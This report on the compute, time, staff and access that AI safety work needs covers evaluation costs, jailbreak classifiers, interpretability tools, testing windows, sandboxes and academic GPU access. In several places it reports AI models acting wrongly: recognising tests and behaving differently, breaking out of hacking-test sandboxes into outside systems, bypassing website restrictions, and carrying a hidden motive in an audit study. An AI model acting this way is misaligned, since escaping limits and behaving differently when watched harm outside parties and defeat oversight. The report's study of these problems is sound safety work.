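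Suppose evaluators have 200 tasks, let the model try each one 10 times, and allow 5 million tokens per attempt. If every attempt uses its full allowance, the test uses 10 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, each attempt costs $50 and the whole test costs $100,000.

The assumed price is probably too high for this kind of work. AISI's hacking runs cost about $10 on average, even though their limit was ten times as high. Many runs presumably finished early, and providers usually charge less for text that a model has already processed. At $10 per attempt, the 2,000 attempts would cost $20,000. Irregular's runs, which had a limit of 1,000 steps, cost from under $1 to nearly $100 each, so evaluators need a short trial before they can budget for a large test.

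Looking for rare behaviour takes many more runs. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*pn*). This falls to 5 per cent when *pn* is about 3. So if testers see no misbehaviour in *n* runs, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is below 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. To show that a behaviour occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, they need about 30,000 runs without seeing it. At $50 each, these cost $1.5 million. If the model misbehaves once, they need about 47,000 runs in total to support the same claim, which cost nearly $2.4 million.

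Even these sums are small for a frontier developer. Anthropic's compute bill of $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026 comes to about $43,000 a minute, so the first test would equal a little over two minutes of its compute spending and the second about 35 minutes. But the cost rises in proportion to the rarity of the behaviour. A widely used model may do millions of tasks a day, so a one-in-a-million failure could happen daily. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million would take three million runs and $150 million, or about two and a half days of Anthropic's compute spending.

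More runs also don't help if the test is unrealistic, because the rule of three assumes that test runs are a fair sample of real use. Even thirty thousand clean runs would be weak evidence of how a model behaves with customers if the model recognised the test, and recent models often seem to recognise tests. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code, such as deleting important files, the translations suggested in 16 per cent of cases that Claude suspected a test, although it never said so. The figure was below 1 per cent in a sample of real conversations.

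More chips can't always make up for a shortage of days. Testers with enough chips can do 30,000 runs at the same time, but the steps of a single long attempt have to happen one after another. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a fixed budget among several shorter attempts worked worst on tasks where an agent's actions have lasting effects on its surroundings, as they do in most hacking and software work. Testers with plenty of chips but only a few days can therefore miss what a model could do with more time.

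### Classifiers that check every request

A classifier that screens a model's conversations for misuse has to keep running as long as the model has users, unlike a test, which evaluators can finish.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first published system, in which one language model checked users' requests and another checked Claude's answers. The system added 23.7 per cent to the compute needed to run Claude. In Anthropic's tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety measures, from 86 to 4.4 per cent. Claude's refusal rate in 5,000 ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, which Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* describes as not statistically significant.

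Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe three later systems:

- The *exchange classifier* reads each answer together with the request. This helps it to catch coded language, such as an answer that calls dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", but it costs half as much again as the earlier system.
- The *two-stage cascade* has a small classifier read everything and pass about a tenth of the traffic to a larger one. A false alarm at the first stage only leads to a second check, so the first classifier can be cheap and rather jumpy.
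- The *production system* replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula that uses numbers the protected model has already calculated while writing its answer. On an open model with 27 billion weights, a probe needs about 377,000 FLOP per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion.

| System | Compute relative to the earlier system | Rough addition to the model's own compute | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Refusals in real traffic |
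|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 100% | 24% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 36% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 28% | 7% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5% | 0.8% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The third column assumes that the earlier system in this comparison had the 23.7 per cent overhead reported in the 2025 paper. The result for the production system is close to Anthropic's estimate of about 1 per cent for Claude Opus 4. The differences in robustness are less certain. Red-teamers, people paid to attack the system, found one serious jailbreak of the production system in about 198,000 attempts and two of the exchange classifier in 226,000. These are too few jailbreaks to rank the two reliably.

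The reduction in compute is much better established than the reduction in refusals, which depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that refusals fell by 87 per cent, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent, but the 0.38 per cent is the statistically insignificant increase from the small 2025 sample. Compared with the 0.073 per cent that Cunningham and colleagues report for the earlier system, refusals fell by about a third.

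Overhead matters most when a company has no spare chips. If it has some, a classifier costs money but doesn't reduce the number of requests the company can serve. If all the chips are busy, an overhead of 23.7 per cent means they can serve about 19 per cent fewer requests (1/1.237 is about 0.81). In a pool of 100,000 chips that are all busy, the first system would in effect occupy about 19,000 and the latest about 1,000. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, note that checking everything with a model as capable as the one it protects could double the cost, which would halve the number of requests such a pool could serve.

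For Anthropic, the difference between a 23.7 per cent and a 1 per cent increase in serving costs is larger than what it appears to spend on compute for safety work. By the lower estimate, serving paying customers cost the company $1.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. An extra 23.7 per cent would be about $360 million and an extra 1 per cent would be $15 million, while its safety work appears to use $200 million to $250 million of compute in a quarter. A manager who is short of chips therefore has a strong reason to weaken or delay a safeguard that adds 23.7 per cent, but hardly any reason to do so if it adds only 1 per cent.

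Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind got similar savings with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They sent only the uncertain cases to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though with wide error bars. Google now uses probes of this kind in Gemini. But probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones, and the new methods did little to stop attackers who adapt their prompts to the defence.

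### Fable 5 and the price of a cautious classifier

Classifiers that use little compute can still block too much. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable Claude model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company did this so that people could use Fable 5 for other things while it worked on a more precise classifier. Waiting for that classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months. By August, a retrained classifier had cut diverted biology questions by about 85 per cent, but Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research.

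Anthropic also deliberately set its cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and a later update cut interventions per session by roughly 60 per cent for some users. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, saying that its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. The next version, Fable 5.1, has fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, according to Anthropic.

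These announcements don't give a compute overhead for Fable 5's classifiers or cite a chip shortage as the reason for the broad blocking. Anthropic mostly needed skilled people and a few more weeks. To make the biology classifier more precise, its staff rewrote the rules that define harmful requests, consulted experts, produced new training data, and then retrained and checked the classifier. In the month before the launch, the company had also moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

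### Interpretability tools

The sparse autoencoder is a common interpretability tool. It takes the long list of numbers that a model produces at one point in its calculations and breaks it down into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. Researchers run the model on a very large amount of text, record the numbers it produces at that point, and train the autoencoder to reproduce them.

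The clearest published figure is from Google DeepMind (2024), which released Gemma Scope, a large set of these tools for its small Gemma 2 models. Training the tools took about 15 per cent as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B, a model with 9 billion weights. Google trained that model on 8 trillion tokens, so by the rule of six FLOP per weight per token, the tools took about 6.5 × 10²² FLOP. That is about one part in 8,000 of the compute xAI used to train Grok 4. At the speed Meta recorded for Llama 3 and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, training the tools would cost $70,000 to $140,000.

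Tools for a frontier model would take far more compute. If their share of training compute stayed at 15 per cent, a full set for a model like Grok 4 would take about twice the compute used to train Llama 3 405B. Nobody has shown that the share stays constant, and researchers seldom need tools for every part of a model. OpenAI's superalignment team, which had complained of a shortage of compute, trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-4 itself. The chart of training compute in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2025) covers runs that used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pre-training compute or less. But the autoencoders' accuracy improves very slowly as compute increases. By the formula the team fitted to those runs, halving the part of the error that more compute can remove takes nearly 4,000 times as much compute.

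Tools that follow a calculation from one layer of a model to the next need more compute. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) explains that in a straightforward implementation, the compute grows with the square of the number of layers, so covering 60 layers instead of 4 takes 225 times as much. Better software makes the compute roughly proportional to the number of layers. Even so, the team made tools covering every layer at once only for the two smallest of its five models, with 270 million and 1 billion weights. For the largest, with 27 billion, it covered four layers at a time.

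Storage can be as big a problem as chips. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that Gemma Scope 2 involved storing about 110 petabytes of data. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, keeping all of it would cost $2.2 million a month, many times the estimated computing cost of the first Gemma Scope.

The natural language autoencoders that Anthropic introduced in 2026 are easier to use, because they describe a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences, but they need a lot of compute. Training uses reinforcement learning on two copies of the model, one that learns to turn the activity into text and one that learns to reconstruct the activity from that text. Once trained, the tool writes hundreds of tokens for every point it reads. At 300 tokens per point, reading every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce 3 million tokens, which would cost $30 at the price above of $10 per million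 tokens. Reading the roughly 100,000 agent transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring flags each week would cost $3 million at that length. Anthropic considers the tool impractical for large-scale monitoring during training and uses it on selected cases instead.

The new tool's results may justify the compute it needs. Anthropic trained a Claude Haiku 3.5 model to have a hidden motive and had an auditor look for it. With the new tool, the auditor found the motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3 per cent with other interpretability tools. Anthropic has also used the tool in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

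### Alignment experiments and small models

The altered Haiku is an alignment test model, which researchers deliberately give a fault so that they can study the fault or check whether their methods detect it. Anthropic doesn't say what it cost. As a rough estimate, at the speed of Llama 3's training run, simple retraining of a model with 405 billion weights on 100 million tokens would take about 170 GPU-hours, or $250 to $500. Reinforcement learning would cost more, because the model has to generate its own attempts first. Studying how pre-training itself produces a fault would take far more compute, because each variation needs a new pre-training run.

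| Work | Rough cost of compute |
|---|---|
| Retraining a 405-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens | $250–500 |
| Gemma Scope, without storage | $70,000–140,000 |
| Evaluation with 200 tasks and 10 attempts each | $100,000 |
| 30,000 clean runs | $1.5 million |
| The 54 days of Llama 3 training that Meta described | $32–64 million |
| A run as large as Grok 4's | $530 million–$1.05 billion |

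The cost estimates for the two evaluations use the assumed price of $10 per million tokens. The other rows use the same GPU price and Llama 3's training speed. The last estimate is probably too low, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently. On these figures, a company could do the first four kinds of work many times over for a few per cent of the cost of one frontier training run.

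Researchers can do much of this work on small models that fit on a few GPUs, including inventing a method, finding its faults and comparing it with alternatives. In *Exploring generalization in NLAs*, one person trained a natural language autoencoder on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, using activations recorded at 10 places in each of 100,000 documents. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests how far the explanations from such autoencoders can be trusted. Anthropic released its code for training these autoencoders and several finished tools for open models, which saves outsiders part of the cost.

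Small models are a poor substitute for studying a particular large one. A 7-billion-parameter model may never recognise that it is being tested, or may do so for different reasons from Claude's. Researchers who want to know whether a frontier model recognises tests without revealing it have to run that model, and many of them can't get access to its internal activations, even by paying.

### Whether people or chips hold safety work back

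The low costs support the view that safety research depends more on people, ideas and time than on compute. The production version of Anthropic's classifiers needs about one-fortieth of the compute that the exchange version did, mainly because researchers found a better design. No realistic increase in the chip supply over the same period would have matched that saving. Fable 5's users had to wait for better rules and training data. The biggest weakness of the natural language autoencoders is that their explanations are sometimes false, which more compute wouldn't necessarily fix.

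But low spending is weak evidence of low need, because researchers choose projects that fit the chips they can get. Even at Google, compute affected what safety researchers did. Kramár and colleagues mostly avoided training their probes on long texts, which would have taken more than ten times as much compute for similar results, and McDougall and colleagues built their most ambitious tools only for very small models. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that "limited capacity" may delay its measurements of new models or prevent some of them. That phrase could refer to a shortage of staff, compute or both.

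The balance could shift quickly if AI systems do more of the research. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models repeatedly propose and test changes to a program. The system found a probe design that beat the standard ones and showed early promise at inventing attacks on the probes. Such a system can try many more designs than the few a person might try in a week, and each design needs its own training and testing.

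If AI agents proposed 100 alignment experiments a day, each involving the simple retraining in the table, the retraining would occupy about 700 GPUs, a tiny share of what a frontier developer has. If every retrained model also needed the $100,000 evaluation, the evaluations would cost $10 million a day, about four times what Anthropic's safety work appears to use. A human team that runs one such evaluation a week would use well under 1 per cent of Anthropic's apparent safety budget. Automated safety research could therefore need a lot of compute to run the experiments, even if the agents themselves are cheap.

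There are two reasons to doubt that this will happen soon. The first is that AI agents may still be a poor way to spend a large research budget. METR has proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more than the human only on smaller budgets. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* calls the first results underwhelming, although they come from a single contest to train a small language model quickly, and newer models may do better. The second reason is that some safety results are hard to check. A team can automate the search for a better probe because a program can score each candidate. It is much harder to score an argument that a model is trustworthy, and if people have to judge each result, running more experiments will create a backlog.

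The rapid growth in Claude's share of Anthropic's research during 2026 suggests that the first doubt is fading. The second is harder to dismiss, because people and time were probably still scarcer than chips for most safety work in 2026. The main exceptions were tests for very rare behaviour and tools that cover a whole frontier model. A company that expects to automate its safety research should reserve compute for it now, since it signs chip contracts years in advance and its capability researchers will want to automate their work too.

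## What testing records show about time and access

Chips let testers make many attempts at once, but testers also need time, skilled staff, permission to examine the model and a place to run it where it can't do damage. The main sources on these needs are system cards (the reports developers publish with new models), risk reports, outside evaluators' reports and journalism. These sources cover tests before public release much better than tests before internal deployment, whose dates developers seldom publish.

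### From six months to a few days

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Evaluators had a generous six months to test it, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, but access was narrow. According to GPT-4's system card, the outside group that later became METR tested early versions but never had the one OpenAI released. The group also couldn't fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning, or further training, can bring out abilities that a model doesn't otherwise show. More chips would not have removed these limits, because OpenAI held the model's weights.

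In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Some evaluators got less than a week, which one current tester called "reckless". Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

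OpenAI replied that automation had made its evaluations more efficient and that it still tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. The article also criticised the company for sometimes testing earlier checkpoints instead of the version it released. OpenAI said the two were "basically identical".

The point about automation is fair for tests that a program can run and score, but much weaker for long tasks. Anthropic has described single runs of hacking evaluations that took between 10 and 34 hours of active work. A team can finish at most four of the longest runs one after another in a week, however many chips it has. That leaves little chance to notice a faulty setup, fix it and try again.

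Press accounts link the shorter tests to OpenAI's race against its competitors. They also mention fewer resources for testing, which could mean staff, chips or both. But the testers mainly complained about time, and OpenAI chose its own launch dates, so it could have lengthened these tests without buying more GPUs.

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3, published a few days after the article, fits the same pattern. METR described the work as relatively quick and limited to simple agent software, and expected higher scores with more elicitation.

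### Outside testers in 2026

METR got much deeper access the following year. In a pilot exercise that covered 16 February to 16 March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Because the exercise assessed agents that the companies were already using internally, it could influence how they continued to use those agents, but probably not their decision to start.

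Better access doesn't help if the test is too easy. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who notes that METR could not evaluate models' autonomy beyond 13 hours. Longer tests need longer tasks, which experts have to write and check. Hammond also puts the gap between GPT-5.2 and a model as good as GPT-5.6 at three to six months. At that pace, a testing period as long as GPT-4's would often end after a stronger model had appeared.

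The most detailed account of outside access comes from the investigation of an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices to study why the models had behaved this way. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they planned to stay for two days but spent six there over three visits, because OpenAI invited them back to clear up questions and fill gaps in the data.

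The team had plenty of compute because OpenAI gave it free use of its models and unusually high rate limits, which cap how much someone can ask of a model in a given time. In less than a month, the team used about $400,000 worth, or about $133,000 per investigator. The investigators had around 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to go through, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

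A shortage of people and time was the main limit on this investigation, and compute partly made up for it. Under ordinary rate limits, the investigation would have produced less in the same six days. Rate limits could therefore hold back a future investigation even at a company with spare chips, because the company decides how many of them outsiders can use.

Outside reviews can also come late. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 5 November 2026. Anthropic's report, released in August, covered the models the company had on 15 July, 16 weeks before the review. METR's evaluators agree that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but they think the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A company can act on such a disagreement most easily before it starts relying on a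 model.

The same evaluators also assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster.

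| Date | Test or investigation | Time | Model examined | Limits that testers reported | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | GPT-4, before release | Six months | Early versions (outside group) | No fine-tuning, no final version | Access |
| Early 2025 | New OpenAI models, before release | Days, sometimes under a week | Sometimes earlier checkpoints | Too little time, fewer resources | Calendar time |
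| April 2025 | METR's test of o3 | "Relatively short" | Pre-release version | Simple agent software only | Calendar time |
| Feb–March 2026 | METR's pilot at four companies | Four-week window | Best internal models, with raw reasoning | Some redactions | Unclear |
| July–Aug 2026 | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Six days on site | Transcripts from the incident | Incomplete data, unreliable AI analysis | Staff and calendar time |
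| Nov 2026 | METR's review at Anthropic | Published 16 weeks after the models' cut-off date | Anthropic's models of 15 July | Redactions | Timing and disclosure |

None of these cases clearly involved a shortage of chips, though the "fewer resources" at OpenAI in 2025 may have included fewer chips. The table doesn't represent all testing well, because the companies choose which evaluators get access and evaluators write most about their unusual cases.

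Government testers may run short of staff too. One American proposal would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, to evaluate models before release, but would let a developer release its model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that this requirement would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

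### A safe place to run the test

Evaluators normally test AI agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where an agent can run programs without affecting anything outside it. A sandbox needs machines, engineers and maintenance, and testers without a good one may have to wait even when they have a model, a budget and available chips.

Hacking tests need the strongest isolation because testers switch off many of the public version's safeguards to measure what the model can do. They also give it hard problems that reward persistence and looking for ways around obstacles.

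In 2026 several of these environments failed. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI monitored its models' reasoning during much of its training and most internal coding work, but not during the evaluations involved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

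Anthropic found four incidents in which its models got into outsiders' systems during hacking tests. One outside partner had built all the tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. OpenAI later reported a similar mistake at Irregular, one of its testing partners.

In a separate test, AISI deliberately provided an internet connection. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

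These failures make it harder to act on AISI's finding that hacking tests need very large token budgets. OpenAI found that agents using an extremely large amount of reasoning effort mainly drove the Hugging Face incident. Without a strong sandbox, testers must therefore choose between a small budget, which can make a dangerous model look safe, and a large one, which gives the model more opportunity to escape.

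Badly designed tasks added to the danger. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and METR found that many of the agents involved had been given impossible tasks. Those 198 tasks were 22 per cent of the total but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Removing impossible tasks as a precaution would take little computing power, but it takes expert time because it is often hard to tell whether a hacking problem has a solution.

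The incidents interrupted testing. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs on 19 July, and on 26 August it wrote that some research was slowly resuming while other work still needed better protection. Anthropic paused hacking tests of its unreleased models by outside testers and briefly paused its own. Both had resumed by 31 August, when Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). During those weeks, the lack of a safe environment limited testing more than the number of chips did.

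Anthropic now asks outside testers of models with reduced cyber safeguards to take several precautions:

- They should keep the sandbox off the internet by default and check its configuration before every evaluation.
- They should have the model itself look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.
- They should confirm that each task has a solution, and tell the model what is off limits.
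- They should monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, and stop any run that goes out of bounds.

Most of this work has to happen before the first real result, so a tester with only a week may spend much of that time preparing. Testers can reuse a sandbox, which should make later evaluations quicker, but each new model may be better at escaping than the last.

Monitoring also needs compute. OpenAI is using significantly more of it to monitor its models' reasoning, and now requires this monitoring for all tool-using evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Smaller monitors could reduce the compute needed, as they have for customer safeguards.

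Checking old tests is also a big job. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. If transcripts averaged 10,000 tokens and the price was $10 per million tokens, the review would have cost about $920,000. The cost may have been higher, because runs that last many hours produce far longer transcripts. Anthropic can easily afford this. An earlier, narrower search in July had relied on AI agents and missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, and they included the fourth incident, from January.

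In October, Anthropic reported further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on other sites, some of them run by American government agencies. The company considered the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026). AISI has also stopped giving models internet access by default in its hacking tests.

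This makes tests safer but less like real use. Customers' agents search the web, fill in forms and log in to services, and testers now have to imitate those services or leave them out. A known weakness of imitations is that models may recognise them. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident to test newer models, the models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so Anthropic is cautious about inferring how they would behave in the real world.

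A convincing copy of the web would reduce the problem, but building one takes engineers as well as servers. Another option is to allow real connections and monitor them closely. Anthropic accepts that some outside evaluations need the internet, and will work with the evaluators to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that acts outside its permitted limits.

Stricter requirements may be hardest on small evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near-misses and increased its security spending. An initial scan found no evidence that agents had hacked outsiders during its evaluations. A developer will reasonably ask for such checks before sharing an unreleased model, and an academic group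 may be unable to afford them.

### Evaluators inside the company

One answer to short test windows is to have outside evaluators, called embedded evaluators, work inside the company all year. They have access similar to an employee's, so they can examine checkpoints, training methods and internal monitoring long before a model is ready for release. By the time the launch date is set, they already know the systems and have working tools.

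Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the behaviour began much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gives three general reasons for testing earlier: a model can cause serious harm during internal deployment, the risk depends partly on the company's own controls, and models may recognise when someone is testing them.

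Even a long test period before public release would not have covered the OpenAI model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release it. One of the four Anthropic incidents also involved an internal research model. Evaluators with access throughout development would have had a chance to examine both models, though OpenAI's own staff noticed some early signs in May without grasping their importance.

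In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to embedded evaluators, who would verify that it follows its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares them with bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

Some of this has since happened:

- On 9 September, Anthropic announced an agreement with METR to investigate its four incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic says it will give METR as much time as METR considers necessary.
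- On 15 October, the company announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.
- On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research.

The METR team at Anthropic has six members, who work in the company's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Six people can't follow everything at a company whose records include hundreds of millions of transcripts. They will have to rely heavily on AI agents, as the investigators at OpenAI did, and will probably need a lot of the company's compute. Embedded evaluators may therefore be short of staff rather than days, or short of compute if the company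 gives them too little.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff for the job, isn't independent enough and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those people. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

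METR's published work is partial evidence against the charge that it lacks independence. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold and disclosed how much evidence the company had redacted. It also doesn't accept payment from OpenAI for its assessments, although it took the free credits. But in its report on the Hugging Face incident, METR admits that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, but an evaluator that depends on invitations still has a reason to be careful about how it criticises its host.

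In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that OpenAI's November agreements fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Mowshowitz still welcomes the agreements and considers the four assessors credible.

Evaluators need good tests as well as access. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, also considers evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests important. Repeating a test is difficult when it depends on an internal model, a company's private tools and evidence that outsiders cannot see.

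Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators don't get enough access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight in decisions. The last problem is the hardest to solve. Embedded evaluators can start months earlier than traditional testers, but if they conclude that a model needs another month of testing, the company can still release it on the planned date.

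## What surveys show about compute for outside researchers

Embedded evaluators can use a company's chips, but most academic and non-profit researchers have to find their own. Surveys suggest that a typical academic can use about four GPUs at a time. But these surveys are small, the best dates from 2024, and hardly any deal specifically with safety research.

### What academics can use

Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in several countries for *$100K or 100 Days*. They recruited respondents over three weeks in April 2024 through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, and about 60 per cent were PhD students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10 per cent of all respondents had any access to H100s, and 85 per cent had no budget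 for renting chips in the cloud.

Respondents also complained about queues and networks. Some waited two or three days for a GPU, and longer before conference deadlines. At 41 per cent of respondents' institutions, the cluster could not run one job across several servers, which limits the size of model that researchers there can study. The weights of Llama 3 405B take up about 810 gigabytes, but a server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs has only 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. A researcher with one such server would have to compress the weights, which might alter the behaviour under study.

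Two-thirds of respondents rated their satisfaction with their cluster at three out of five or lower. Khandelwal and colleagues interpret this as dissatisfaction, although three is the middle of the scale. Most respondents also wanted to run experiments that needed more compute than their hardware allowed, which is better evidence of a shortage.

For *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 5,889 papers about large general-purpose models that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024, and surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers. Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, but the mean was 46 because a few projects used a great many. Only about one paper in six stated a number. For 140 papers, the team could compare the published number with the author's survey answer, and 46 per cent of those authors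 had used more GPUs than the paper reported. Some of the extra GPUs went to experiments that were never published, so a published paper tends to understate the computing power the research took.

There is little newer evidence on GPU numbers, and *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still relies on the April 2024 survey. It also presents evidence that funding is becoming more unequal. Over the most recent year of data, research spending at the 90th percentile of American computing departments with PhD programmes rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles barely changed. The typical academic may therefore still have about four GPUs while the best-funded groups have many more.

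### Surveys of safety researchers

No published survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to ask safety researchers how many chips they can use. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed experts in AI safety and ethics, but asked about obstacles to research with human participants. The experts ranked lack of time first, then funding, then finding participants. MATS Research, which trains people for safety careers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 about the staff the field needs.

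An older Alignment Forum post, *Alignment researchers, how useful is extra compute for you?*, did ask the right question. It also said that EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had plenty of compute at the time and was looking for alignment researchers who could use some, with as little bureaucracy as possible.

GPU counts also leave out the growing expense of using company models. At 2024 prices, the $400,000 worth of model use in the Hugging Face investigation would have bought about 21 Nvidia A100s, the data-centre GPU that Hao and colleagues found most often in papers. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that benchmarks of security skills are becoming too expensive to build because larger tests use so much compute, and that testers often share one connection that has a usage cap.

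### Four GPUs beside a company's cluster

Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated how long academic hardware would need to repeat well-known training runs. The developers of Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion weights, trained it on 64 GPUs in three days. Four A100s would need 41 days with standard settings, or 18 with the best combination of memory-saving and speed-up techniques. Training Pythia-6.9B on four A100s would take 170 days even with those techniques. The team timed a few training steps and extrapolated, so a real run might take somewhat longer.

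A safety project makes a more relevant comparison. Training Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's set of interpretability tools for small models, took roughly 6.5 × 10²² FLOP. An A100 can do 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16-bit precision. If four of them ran at 40 per cent of that speed, close to what Meta got from its H100s, the job would take

6.5 × 10²² ÷ (4 × 3.1 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁸ seconds,

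or about 4.2 years. The speeds in the Pythia-6.9B benchmark were higher and would bring this down to nearly two and a half years, still far longer than an academic can keep the GPUs. Anthropic's safety work appears to use at least 40,000 H100-equivalents. At the speed of Meta's Llama 3 run, they could do the same amount of arithmetic in a little over an hour.

Company researchers have to share their chips too. If 500 people shared those 40,000 H100-equivalents equally, each would still have 80, about 60 times the 1.3 that four A100s are worth. This gap matters less when a company publishes its results, because an outsider can download the finished Gemma Scope tools and study them on a single GPU.

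### Public and donated compute

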